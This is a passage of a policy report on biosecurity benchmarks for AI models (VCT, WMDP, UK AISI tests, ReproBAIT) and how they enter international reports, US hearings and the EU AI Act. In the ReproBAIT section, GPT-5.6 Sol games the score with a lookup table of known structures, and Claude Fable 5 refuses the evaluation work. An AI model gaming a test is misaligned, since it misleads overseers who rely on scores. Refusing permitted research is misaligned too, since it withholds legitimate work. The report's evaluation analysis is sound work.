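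UK AISI's open-ended format prevents a model from finding the right answer by eliminating wrong ones, but it makes marking harder. UK AISI had language models mark the troubleshooting answers and was still working on how to check their marking. VCT doesn't have this problem, because software can compare the statements a model selects with an answer key.

UK AISI also tested whether models could write complete laboratory protocols. Language models marked each protocol out of 10, and a score below five meant it lacked something essential. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and scientists confirmed in a laboratory that selected ones worked. Writing a protocol is closer to practical help than answering WMDP's multiple-choice questions. Models did less well at designing plasmids, the circular pieces of DNA that genetic engineers use. They could find the necessary sequences online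 but struggled to complete a design, for instance because they joined pieces in the wrong order.

The chapter also reports uplift results. Non-experts who used leading models to write a virology protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who used only the internet. Odds differ from probability. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% of the AI group did. UK AISI's uncertainty range is 2.8 to 7.9 times the odds, or about 41% to 66% in this example. The participants only had to write the protocol, not carry it out.

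In other internal studies, beginners with a language model succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. UK AISI gives no figures for these studies in the chapter. Heavier use may not have caused the success, since more motivated or better organised people may both ask more questions and do better work.

Keeping the tests private lets UK AISI ask questions it would not want to publish, but it limits outside checks even more than VCT's restricted access does. UK AISI also doesn't name the models in its charts, so a developer can't use the report to find out how its own model did or compare that result with its VCT score. The tests get their authority from the institute, and that could matter more to officials than whether outsiders can check them. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) calls the report a "clear,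 authoritative picture" of what leading AI systems can and cannot do. UK AISI is more cautious in the report itself. It describes performance on controlled tasks as a proxy that may not carry over to the real world, and warns that it may be underestimating what models can do because it often can't train them further or give them as much computing time as they could use.

UK AISI planned to publish the report regularly, but the list of posts on its website included no second edition by late November 2026. The published figures therefore cover models released up to October 2025, which newer models have since surpassed.

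### ReproBAIT, a benchmark built with SecureBio

In October 2026, UK AISI and SecureBio published *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a coding agent could rebuild a biological AI tool from its description, an ability that question sets can't measure well. Coding agents are language models that write and run software over many steps, and biological AI tools are specialised models that propose new proteins or molecules. Some developers keep their tools' code private, either to make money or to limit misuse, but may still publish a paper describing how the tool works.

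The test works as follows.

1. The agent receives the data for training the tool and either the abstract of the original paper or the whole paper.
2. It has 12 hours, one graphics processor and no internet access in which to design, program and train its own version.
3. A separate computer scores the result on material that the agent has not seen.
4. The researchers divide that score by the original tool's score on the same measure. They call the result "reproduction fidelity", and 100% means that the copy did as well as the original.

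The team chose three tools: ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences to fit a given shape; RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures; and an unnamed commercial tool for designing molecules. They tested one function of each. Four models each made three attempts at each tool with the abstract and three with the full paper, for a total of 72 attempts. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T. The team also tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but it refused the work.

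| Tool | Complexity score | Best attempt with the full paper | Original code after 12 hours' training | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial molecule designer | 25.7 | 101.4% | Not available | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN | 42.7 | 112.5% | 89% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3 | 72.9 | 60.0%, excluding copied structures | 0% | $31.24 |

All four models did about as well as the commercial tool on the share of generated molecules that were chemically valid, but that measure was easy to satisfy and does not show whether the molecules would be useful. The tool Claude Opus 5 built beat ProteinMPNN on its main measure. Muthupandiyan and colleagues do not conclude that it is a better tool, because the agent was trying to maximise that one score and ProteinMPNN's developers were not.

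The results for RFdiffusion3 show that scores can be misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 100% by building a lookup table that returned known protein structures instead of reproducing the tool. Between 86% and 98% of its output was nearly identical to entries in a public database. Claude Opus 5's two best attempts scored 57.9% and 60.0%, but almost none of their structures contained beta sheets, one of the two main patterns in which proteins fold. In the original tool's output, 98 of 100 structures contained them. Proteins without beta sheets may pass the scoring test more easily. The researchers found these problems by examining the output, and concluded that no attempt had clearly reproduced the tool. A regulator relying only on a pass mark would have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded.

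RFdiffusion3's own code also scored zero after 12 hours of training, so the agents may have failed only because the time limit was too short.

Access to the full paper raised average fidelity from 84.5% to 92.2% for ProteinMPNN but made almost no difference for the commercial tool, whose scores were already near the maximum. One possible reason the paper did not help more is that the models had memorized the tools during training. An automated check found clear or suggestive signs of this in 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts, but in only three of the 24 for the commercial tool, whose code has never been public. The commercial tool is therefore better evidence of how well secrecy protects a tool, although it was also the simplest of the three. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding code is not enough to keep a tool's capabilities under control, at least if someone can obtain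 suitable training data. Because they tested only three tools, they do not generalize about which ones an agent can rebuild.

The abstract on UK AISI's web page for the study is more alarming than the one in the paper. In the paper, Muthupandiyan and colleagues write that developers "may need to be" more cautious about what they publish, and that re-creation could "weaken" efforts to restrict access to risky tools. On the web page, they write "need to be" and "invalidate" instead. The paper's wording fits the results better, because the agents reproduced single functions and did not clearly reproduce the most complex tool.

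Seven of the 11 authors work at UK AISI and four at SecureBio, and both organisations are represented among the lead and the senior authors. SecureBio's engineers helped to adapt the technical systems, and the authors thank SecureBio's Seth Donoughe for helping to frame the original research question. SecureBio therefore helped to decide what a government institute would measure, as well as supplying test questions.

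This gives SecureBio influence, but it does not give VCT or any other SecureBio test official status. The study also does not require developers to run ReproBAIT or set a score at which they must act. It suggests that future versions should define success for each tool in advance, and any rule based on the test would need those definitions. Because UK AISI co-wrote the study, it could not review ReproBAIT as an outsider if someone later proposed the test as a standard.

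In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published two weeks before ReproBAIT, UK AISI says it wants to help establish good practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", but is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. A benchmark that UK AISI has helped to build would have an advantage in that process, though the document's stated aims do not propose one.

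### The international network and the Shanghai AI Laboratory

Government institutes also test models together. The joint US-UK tests of 2024 included biology, but the later joint work that UK AISI has publicised concentrates on other risks. An international exercise in July 2025 tested AI agents on risks including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. In July 2026, the UK and US jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3. That month, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of institutes from several countries, met in Seoul to continue work on good practice in evaluation. Biology tests may be harder to share, since each government has its own secrecy rules and the most informative questions are often the most sensitive. Institutes would also find it easier to agree on how to run tests than on a common set of hazardous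 questions.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, has used a nonprofit benchmark more directly. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* assesses risk partly by comparing models with an expert score of 79% on the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, an American nonprofit's test of general research skills. Of the four uses, this is running the benchmark and publishing the results, which does not oblige other developers to do the same.

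A regulator could easily adopt an expert score as a threshold. A threshold of 79% would be nearly twice the median scientist's score on OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA, which has no answer choices.

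## How did benchmark results reach the International AI Safety Report and lawmakers?

NIST, UK AISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory write mainly for people who test models. The International AI Safety Report has a wider readership of ministers and their advisers. It has cited a VCT result since October 2025. That December, a witness cited VCT to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. Both the report and the witness used the test as evidence of what AI models can do, without requiring anyone to run it.

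### Who writes and reviews the Report

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, started the Report. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and staff of UK AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, run its secretariat. According to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a team of more than 30 people has full discretion over the content. The team summarises scientific evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations.

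Outside specialists read the early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society organisations and an advisory panel. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU and the UN, nominate the panel's members. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers decide which comments to adopt. Nominating a panel member therefore does not mean that a government has accepted the Report's claims or approved the tests behind them.

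Some of the reviewers have a stake in those tests. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 edition, which relies on their published results. The informal reviewers included Seth Donoughe of SecureBio and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whose organisations worked together on VCT. These reviewers know the benchmarks well, and the Report would probably be less accurate without their help. But reviewing a benchmark would mean checking its questions, answer key and choice of experts, which the Report's process doesn't require anyone to do.

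In a foreword to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw describes the world's frameworks for managing AI risk as immature, "with limited quantitative benchmarks". He names thresholds for dangerous capabilities as a practical approach but doesn't propose a particular test.

### From OpenAI's own tests to VCT

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, after WMDP and LAB-Bench but before VCT. Its main text on biological and chemical weapons mentions neither WMDP nor LAB-Bench. Bengio's team relied mostly on OpenAI's tests of its own models. One chart compares GPT-4o with o1, a model released four months later, on six kinds of weapons-related question. The largest gain the team highlights is from 15% to 80%, on questions about releasing a biological weapon.

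The team also reported that accuracy at finding errors in laboratory plans had risen from 57% to 73%. That task resembles ProtocolQA, but the team did not say who wrote the questions. It warned that the field had few standardised benchmarks and that OpenAI had not released the details of some tests. Nobody outside the company could therefore judge how well a score of 80% reflected the practical difficulties.

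VCT first appeared in the series nine months later, in a short update between editions. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write that AI systems could soon help users develop biological weapons, and cite VCT's 94% result as an example. They call the evidence "limited and contested". Many of the studies had not been peer reviewed or independently replicated, and experts still disagreed about whether current models would substantially help a realistic attacker.

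The October update also warns that benchmark questions can leak into training data and that a high score doesn't guarantee reliability in practice. Its sources on the flaws of evaluations include an analysis by FutureHouse, the builder of LAB-Bench, which concluded that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test, are probably wrong. Outsiders can check a benchmark this way only if they can see its questions, and few people have access to VCT's.

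A second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, on safeguards, followed in November. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in its introduction that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had put stronger protections on new models. The companies' tests had not shown that the models were dangerous, but could not rule it out. An inconclusive result can still cost a company money if its own policy calls for safeguards whenever it can't rule out a danger.

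| Publication | Evidence from tests | Claim it supports | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 edition | OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o and o1 | Models are improving quickly at weapons-related tasks | Few standardised benchmarks, and some test details unavailable |
| October 2025 update | VCT, described as "one study" | Models could soon help people develop biological weapons | Evidence limited and contested |
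| November 2025 update | Developers' tests before release | Three developers had reason to add safeguards | Tests could not rule out misuse |
| February 2026 edition | VCT, again as "one study", and scores that companies reported | Models match or exceed experts on many relevant benchmarks | Uncertain effect on real-world risk |

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues use VCT in three places, including the box of key information at the start of the biology section and the main text. In both, they use it as evidence that models can supply some "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that people usually gain only by working in a laboratory. VCT only partly supports this, because it shows that a model can answer written questions about practical problems, but not that a beginner could carry out the advice.

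The third use is harder to defend. Bengio and colleagues cite VCT alongside two company documents for the claim that AI systems may give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone. One of the company documents describes an experiment that compared people who had a model with people who had only the internet. VCT made no such comparison, and its questions cover ordinary virology. The model did outscore virologists who could search the web, which is relevant but indirect evidence for the claim. Bengio and colleagues add that larger studies are needed to confirm it.

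### How the wording of the 94% result changed

SecureBio originally found that o3 outperformed 94% of virologists, each of whom worked alone on questions from their own specialities. Others repeated the 94% figure but left out most of the conditions.

| Where | Model | Comparison | Caution nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, April 2025 | o3 | "94% of virologists", in their own specialities | The test does not measure hazardousness as such |
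| October 2025 update | "current language models" | "94% of tested subject experts" | Evidence limited and contested |
| 2026 edition, key information | "a recent model" | "94% of domain experts" | Material barriers, and the difficulty of uplift studies |
| 2026 edition, main text | o3 | "94% of domain experts" | Evidence of real-world help is mixed |

Only the October update kept the word "tested". Without it, a reader may assume that the figure describes the whole profession rather than the virologists SecureBio recruited. But the October update also generalizes one model's result to current language models. AI Frontiers handled this better in its early account, which says that several advanced models outperform most human experts.

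Neither publication mentions that the virologists answered questions in their own specialities. This makes the result look weaker than it was, because specialists are harder to beat in their own field than on a general virology exam. Leaving out the scores makes the result look stronger, because a minister who reads that a model outperformed 94% of experts would probably not guess that it got 56% of the questions wrong, or that the experts' average score was 22%.

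The phrase "troubleshooting virology lab protocols" may also mislead, since it could describe work at a laboratory bench. The key information box omits the names of the test and the model, so readers need the main text to learn that the result concerns o3, and the reference list to find the study.

*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post that summarises the 2026 edition for a general audience, omits some of its caveats. The post repeats that o3 outperforms 94% of domain experts and calls this a "qualitative leap" from providing information to providing hands-on knowledge. Bengio and colleagues had claimed only that models can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge. The post also leaves out their warning about material barriers, although it ends by calling for laboratory studies of how much AI helps people.

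None of these versions would be specific enough for a law. The phrase "outperforms 94% of domain experts" doesn't identify the experts or the questions, so a legislator who copied it into a bill would have to look them up in SecureBio's study.

### Scores as a share of expert performance

The 2026 edition also has a chart of how leading models have done over time on benchmarks that resemble weapons-related tasks. Each line shows the best score any model had achieved by a given date, as a percentage of the experts' score on the same benchmark. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the best models now approach or exceed expert performance on a range of these tests.

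The conversion puts different tests on one scale, but each line then depends on how well the experts did, as the published scores of the three nonprofit benchmarks illustrate.

| Benchmark | Expert score | Model score | Model as a share of experts | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22.1% | 43.8% (o3) | 198% | 452% |
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | 79% | 78% (o3) | 99% | 127% |
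| WMDP | 60% | 87% (o1) | 145% | 167% |

On this scale, o3 looks twice as good at VCT as at ProtocolQA because the experts found VCT harder, although o3 answered a much larger share of the ProtocolQA questions correctly. The scale also makes weak models look better than they are on multiple-choice tests. Someone who guessed every answer on WMDP would get about 25%, which is 42% of the experts' score.

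How a model compares with experts also depends on which expert score is used. On OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA without answer choices, a model that scored 40% would reach 95% of the median scientist's score but only 74% of the scientists' consensus score. Each line tracks the best result so far, so it cannot fall even if most new models do worse.

Bengio and colleagues list one document from OpenAI, one from Anthropic and two from Google as the sources of the chart's data. They also cite the OpenAI document for the company's decision to treat GPT-5 as having "High" biological capability, and the Anthropic document for the safeguards on Claude Opus 4. In the Report's references, an asterisk marks work by AI companies, including preprints with at least half of their authors from such companies. All four of the chart's sources have an asterisk, but the VCT study does not.

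Even so, nonprofits probably wrote some of the questions behind the chart. Mueller and Donoughe say that all three companies have cited SecureBio's benchmarks in model cards or risk frameworks for major releases. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, also from 2025, uses both SecureBio's troubleshooting questions and FutureHouse's ProtocolQA. This doesn't establish which nonprofit's questions were used for each line of the chart, but it means that a list of companies doesn't reliably show who designed the tests.

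It also affects how much the chart adds to the 94% result. If some of the companies' scores come from VCT or other SecureBio questions, a flaw in those questions would affect both the chart and the 94% result, though a reader could easily take them as separate findings from industry and a nonprofit. UK AISI's private tests support SecureBio's finding better than the chart does.

### What the Report says about the limits of the tests

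Bengio and colleagues' main caveat, placed directly after the 94% figure in the key information, is that someone who wants to make a weapon still has to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complex procedures. Some experts argue that these remain serious obstacles for beginners. Question-based benchmarks can't measure these obstacles, so even a perfect score wouldn't settle that argument.

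Uplift studies could help, but they are rare because of the same legal and safety problems that lead testers to use proxies. Researchers often use harmless tasks instead, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria. Governments often classify what they know about other states' use of AI, so the public evidence may be missing some of the most relevant cases.

Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether existing evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk. Most evaluations cover one AI system at a time, so they would underestimate the risk if an attacker used several together, such as a chatbot that operates a specialised biological tool. They would overestimate it if a model that answers separate questions well could not guide someone through a whole project. Developers also report their results in varying detail and withhold some completely because they are sensitive.

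Experts also disagree about whom the models help. If AI mainly makes skilled people more efficient, comparing a model with virologists is useful because it shows whether the model knows things that specialists don't. But researchers need to test beginners to find out whether AI makes them capable, which may be the greater danger. VCT is often cited in support of that concern, although no beginners took part in its comparison.

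Chemical weapons have received less attention than biological ones. Of the three nonprofit benchmarks, only WMDP has a set of chemistry questions, and the Report's discussion of biological and chemical risks does not mention it.

### The House hearing on AI and biology

On 17 December 2025, the oversight subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing on biosecurity and AI. Mueller and Donoughe say that speakers referred to VCT throughout, and they describe it as the "leading reference point" for discussions of biological risk from AI. That is SecureBio's view of its own test, and the phrase has no legal meaning.

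VCT has a more modest role in the written documents from the hearing. Pannu (2025), a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, mentions it in one sentence of *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD*, writing that some language models now outperform expert virologists. Pannu does not give the 94% figure. This makes the sentence less likely to suggest false precision, but members of Congress can't learn from it how many virologists the models outperformed.

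The sentence comes in a survey of what AI can do for biology, before the discussion of risks. In the same survey, Pannu cites LAB-Bench as a measure of how well models can help with practical research and reports steadily rising scores. FutureHouse built the benchmark for a similar purpose. The testimony doesn't mention WMDP.

Pannu also cites ABC-Bench, a SecureBio benchmark for AI agents, on which the best models outperformed most human experts at tasks such as managing laboratory robots and designing DNA fragments. But the testimony also reports that models did not yet outperform experts on Humanity's Last Exam and were far from working as independent colleagues on BixBench, which tests how well agents analyze biological data. The full survey shows that whether models outperform experts depends on the task, which a single figure from VCT can't show.

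Pannu made five recommendations to Congress:

- Give CAISI the authority to define which biological AI models pose risks to society.
- Fund CAISI to track language models, AI agents and laboratory robots, "using benchmarks and evaluations".
- Have the White House science office develop controls on the most sensitive biological data.
- Make sure that the National Institutes of Health covers AI-designed agents and toxins in its revision of biosafety rules.
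- Pass a law on gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order.

The benchmark results are most relevant to the second recommendation, which would fund more government testing. It might lead CAISI to buy or run tests such as VCT, but it would not require developers to use them. Pannu notes that companies can report their safety results to CAISI but that no federal law requires them to.

In the testimony, Pannu also proposes that CAISI develop evaluations for biological AI models, with the results linked to standards for reducing risk. For example, a developer whose model could design working viruses might have to keep its code private. A test whose scores triggered such requirements could become a formal reference point. But VCT and WMDP are question sets for language models and could not easily fill that role. According to Pannu, experts had not yet agreed on which capabilities of biological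 models are dangerous or how to evaluate them.

Other documents from the hearing, from both parties, don't mention benchmarks. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* gives excerpts from three exchanges, about using AI to identify biological threats, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and early signs of misuse. In *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, Clarke (2025), the subcommittee's senior Democrat, mostly criticises the Trump administration's record on public health. The committee's excerpts cover only a small part of the session, so speakers may have discussed VCT at other points, and SecureBio's statement may be accurate.

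SecureBio also reaches officials more directly. Mueller and Donoughe report that in 2025 their team gave a national security briefing on what leading models can do, presented to a committee that advises the government on export controls, and briefed CAISI staff who were working on biology-related standards. These briefings leave less of a public record than testimony, but they could matter more because officials can ask SecureBio how it obtained a result before deciding what to do with it.

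### What Congress's research service tells members

Almost a year after the hearing, VCT had not become part of the standard briefing for Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, updated on 16 November 2026, explains that AI might increase a person's knowledge or skills in biology, but cites no benchmark to show by how much. It gives more space to the possibility that AI-generated biological designs will not work when made.

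Some of the bills in the briefing could lead to the use of a benchmark. One Senate bill, S. 3952, would have NIST establish standards and evaluation tools for AI, and it also addresses the unintended use of AI to develop chemical and biological threats. NIST would then need a way to measure that danger. Existing tests would be obvious candidates, although the Congressional Research Service does not link the bill to any of them.

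The government has moved faster on DNA synthesis. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy that requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which must check their customers and the sequences they order. The policy is narrower than the law Pannu recommended because it depends on federal funding. It places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers, so a model's benchmark score does not affect who must comply.

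## Does any law or regulatory code require these benchmarks?

The EU AI Act, the EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not name WMDP, VCT or LAB-Bench. Each leaves the choice of test largely to the developer. VCT has come closest to formal status, through a contract under which SecureBio is to build it into the European Commission's framework for assessing models.

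| Text | Status | What it asks for instead of a named benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law | Evaluation with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary, but a recognised way to show compliance with the Act | State-of-the-art evaluations, which may include benchmarks |
| California's SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | A published framework covering standards and "industry-consensus best practices" |
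| New York's RAISE Act | Law, due to take effect in January 2027 | A similar published framework |
| US Senate bill S. 2938 | Bill, introduced in September 2025 | Testing by the federal government |

### Benchmarks and the classification of models

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties on general-purpose models for those "with systemic risk", roughly those whose failure or misuse could do harm across the EU. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations meets this test. The Commission can also designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the size of the training data, the number of users, and benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities.

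Article 51 lists no benchmarks but lets the Commission add some as technology develops. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, a binding measure that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. It could therefore make a nonprofit's test a formal reference point without new legislation. VCT would be an odd choice because Article 51 concerns a model's overall capability, and a model could be strong in virology but unremarkable elsewhere.

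Vanschoren (2025) argues in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* that tests of specific dangers should count too. The study is one of six that outside experts wrote for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The European Commission (2025) presents the collection as scientific groundwork for applying the Act, but the collection's editors state that the recommendations are the authors' opinions, not the Commission's position.

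Vanschoren worries that general tests could miss a model that is behind the leaders overall but still helps with attacks. The proposed solution has two stages. Every general-purpose model would first go through fairly cheap tests, mostly of general capability. Models that scored below a threshold and raised no other warning signs would usually need no further testing. The rest, along with any model intended for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis, would go through tests for particular dangers, including chemical and biological weapons. A group of experts would choose the tests and keep them up to date.

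Vanschoren's study doesn't name WMDP, VCT or LAB-Bench. It names three general testing frameworks: UK AISI's Inspect, AILuminate from the industry consortium MLCommons, and LM Eval Harness from the research group EleutherAI. It also recommends a specific set of tests for cybersecurity, but for weapons it cites only a RAND paper on biological benchmarking and Anthropic's safety measures. WMDP and LAB-Bench are both in the Inspect Evals collection, so a rule based on Inspect could cover them without naming them, though someone would still have to decide which of the collection's many tests counted.

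The term "safety benchmark" is also ambiguous. Vanschoren mainly uses it for tests of how a model tends to behave. AILuminate, for example, sends models prompts designed to draw out dangerous or illegal answers. WMDP and VCT instead measure what a model knows. A model with expert knowledge of virology that reliably refused dangerous requests would look safe on the first kind of test and worrying on the second. Any rule that used the term would need to specify which kind of test it covers.

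### The duty to evaluate

Article 55 requires providers of models in the systemic-risk class to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It is hard to meet both requirements at once because the newest tests are rarely standardised, and Vanschoren notes that safety evaluation lacks common standards. Until a harmonised standard exists, providers can rely on a code of practice drawn up under Article 56. A provider that follows neither the code nor a harmonised standard has to show the Commission that its own approach is adequate.

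EU legislators have since amended the Act. According to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese business news report, the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or explicit content without the subject's consent. None of the changes in the report concerns the evaluation of general-purpose models.

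*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, was published in July 2025 and does not name any benchmarks. The list of methods that Vanschoren quotes from the third draft is just as general. The chapter does cite a report by RAND, a nonprofit, on protecting models from theft as an example of relevant security guidance, but it gives no equivalent example for biology.

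### What the Code requires for weapons risks

The Code lists four risks that every signatory must assess. One is that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for instance by making it much easier for malicious people to obtain a weapon. Signatories must develop scenarios in which this could happen and then run evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art".

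Samwald and colleagues give examples of suitable methods, including question-and-answer sets, benchmarks, uplift studies and "proxy evaluations for classified materials". A signatory doesn't have to use any particular one, so it could comply without a benchmark. It must, however, include open-ended testing, in which evaluators explore the model's behaviour without a fixed set of questions. A company that ran only VCT would not comply.

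Evaluations in a full risk assessment must also meet three standards of quality:

- **Internal validity** means that the result is accurate for the test itself. Signs of this include a large enough sample, repeated runs, and keeping the questions out of the training data.
- **External validity** means that the result is a reasonable proxy for what the model does outside the test.
- **Reproducibility** means that others can get the same result. A company can support this with peer review, independent repetition, or secure release of the test materials to the AI Office.

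WMDP is public, so its results are easier to reproduce, but VCT is better protected against leaks into training data. External validity is the hardest standard for either to meet, because SecureBio's own leaders consider the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk an open question.

Signatories must also get the best performance they can out of the model, using at least as much skill as the attackers in their scenarios. They must sort weapons risk into measurable tiers defined by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. A VCT score would be measurable, but each company sets and justifies its own tiers, so two companies could use the same test and act at very different scores.

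Outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. They need expertise in the risk and must be financially independent of the company. A company can go without them if a proper search finds nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

One qualification the Code suggests for evaluation teams is having designed a published test that is "peer-reviewed or widely used". The builders of a widely used benchmark could therefore count as qualified even if nobody had reviewed it, but the benchmark itself would still have to meet the three standards.

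Before putting a model on the market, the signatory normally sends the AI Office a report with all the relevant results. The report explains how the signatory ran and scored each evaluation and, where possible, how the model compares with people. It also includes at least five random samples of questions and answers from each relevant evaluation, so the Office could see some of VCT's questions. Officials would not have to rely on a phrase like "outperforms 94% of domain experts". The public would get only a summary, if the signatory had to publish one.

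The company may also have to update its report when new findings "materially undermine" the external validity of its evaluations. For example, if researchers showed that high scores on a benchmark were only weakly related to practical skill, a company that had relied on that benchmark might have to reassess its model.

### When lower scores mean fewer duties

Benchmark scores have their most direct legal effect in the Code's provision on "similarly safe or safer models", which lets a company avoid some duties if its new model is no more dangerous than an older "safe reference model". The comparison resembles NIST's use of proxy models, but its result affects a company's duties.

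The company must first show that it knows the reference model well and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. In addition, either the reference model has gone through a full assessment under the Code, or it was on the market before the Code came out. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
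2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on all relevant "state-of-the-art, light-weight benchmarks", apart from negligible error and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. Nothing else known about the new model, such as weaker safeguards, suggests that it is materially more dangerous.

If the new model qualifies for weapons risk, the company no longer needs to have outside evaluators test it for that risk before release, or to give them free access for monitoring afterwards. If it qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report. It still has to evaluate the model and report to the AI Office.

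Suppose a company's reference model scores 44% on VCT and its new model appears to pass by scoring 42%. That two-point gap on one test would be weak support for an exemption, because the Code calls for "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error. VCT has only 322 questions, so if the two results are treated as independent, the new model's true score could be anywhere from about 10 points lower than the reference model's to 6 points higher.

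The choice of benchmarks matters even more. Unlearning, for instance, could lower the new model's WMDP score without making it any worse at troubleshooting experiments. Easy tests can also hide progress, since two models that both score close to 90% on WMDP may differ greatly on harder tasks. The Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks, which gives the AI Office a reason to refuse such a comparison, but nobody has published a list of the benchmarks that qualify.

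Older models raise another problem. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, three months before the Code came out, so o3 meets the condition on dates without a full assessment under the Code. A company could argue that o3 has long been available without a known disaster, and the AI Office could reply that outscoring most virologists on VCT is a reasonable ground for concern. The Code does not settle this disagreement.

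### How a provider could rely on VCT, and how a regulator could object

A company that signed the Code could use VCT in its weapons assessment as follows.

1. It names VCT in its safety framework and sets a score at which it will add safeguards.
2. It obtains the questions from SecureBio and runs them on a version of the model with few safeguards, so that refusals don't lower the score.
3. It adds open-ended testing and evaluations of the risks that VCT doesn't cover, including chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.
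4. It hires independent evaluators to carry out their own tests.
5. It reports the results to the AI Office and explains why they make the remaining risk acceptable.

The first step has legal significance because signatories to the Code agree to implement the processes in their frameworks. A company that promised to run VCT and didn't would be breaking that commitment. It could drop VCT by updating its framework, but would have to record how and why it made the change.

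The AI Office could still reject the assessment. The European Commission (2025) says providers can rely on the safety chapter to comply with the Act, but the chapter states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Office could accept that a VCT score is accurate and still object that the company had not tested the model hard enough, had ignored chemical weapons, or had set the threshold too high. It could not fairly object that a company had not used VCT, because the Code does not require it.

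The Code's definitions leave it unclear whether a popular benchmark would meet its standard for evaluations. The Code requires evaluations to be "state of the art", which "goes beyond best practice". It defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of the most advanced models accept as the best available, so a test could count as best practice simply because the large companies agree on it. If every company ran VCT, that might show that it was best practice but not that it was still state of the art. A company would be safer treating VCT as one part of its evidence and keeping a record of why it chose the test, since the AI Office can ask for one.

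Less advanced methods are acceptable if they can "conclusively" rule out a risk. A low WMDP score might help a company argue this for a small model. But WMDP's builders claim only that a low-scoring model probably lacks dangerous knowledge, which is not conclusive.

Companies that haven't signed the Code have more freedom in principle, but in practice the Code still informs how the Commission judges their alternatives, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026). GovAI finds that the existing rules give providers considerable discretion over biological evaluations. Providers use different methods, human baselines and reporting formats, which makes their results hard to compare. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps people with biological tasks, and wants companies to link each capability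 threshold to a specific response. Its five priorities do not include a single compulsory benchmark.

### The AI Office's contract for weapons evaluations

The AI Office can also test models itself, and it has hired nonprofits to help. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for €9 million of technical support, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The tender had six lots, five for different kinds of risk and one for software to test AI agents.

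The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, describes contractors' work on the risk lots, though the details vary by lot. Contractors would hold workshops with the AI Office to develop risk scenarios and thresholds, bring existing public evaluations into the resulting framework, and build new ones that only the Commission could use. They would also write a standard procedure and reporting template, and carry out red-teaming and uplift studies on request.

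FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, leads the group that won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), lists SecureBio and the nonprofit SaferAI as partners, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. The work will take three years.

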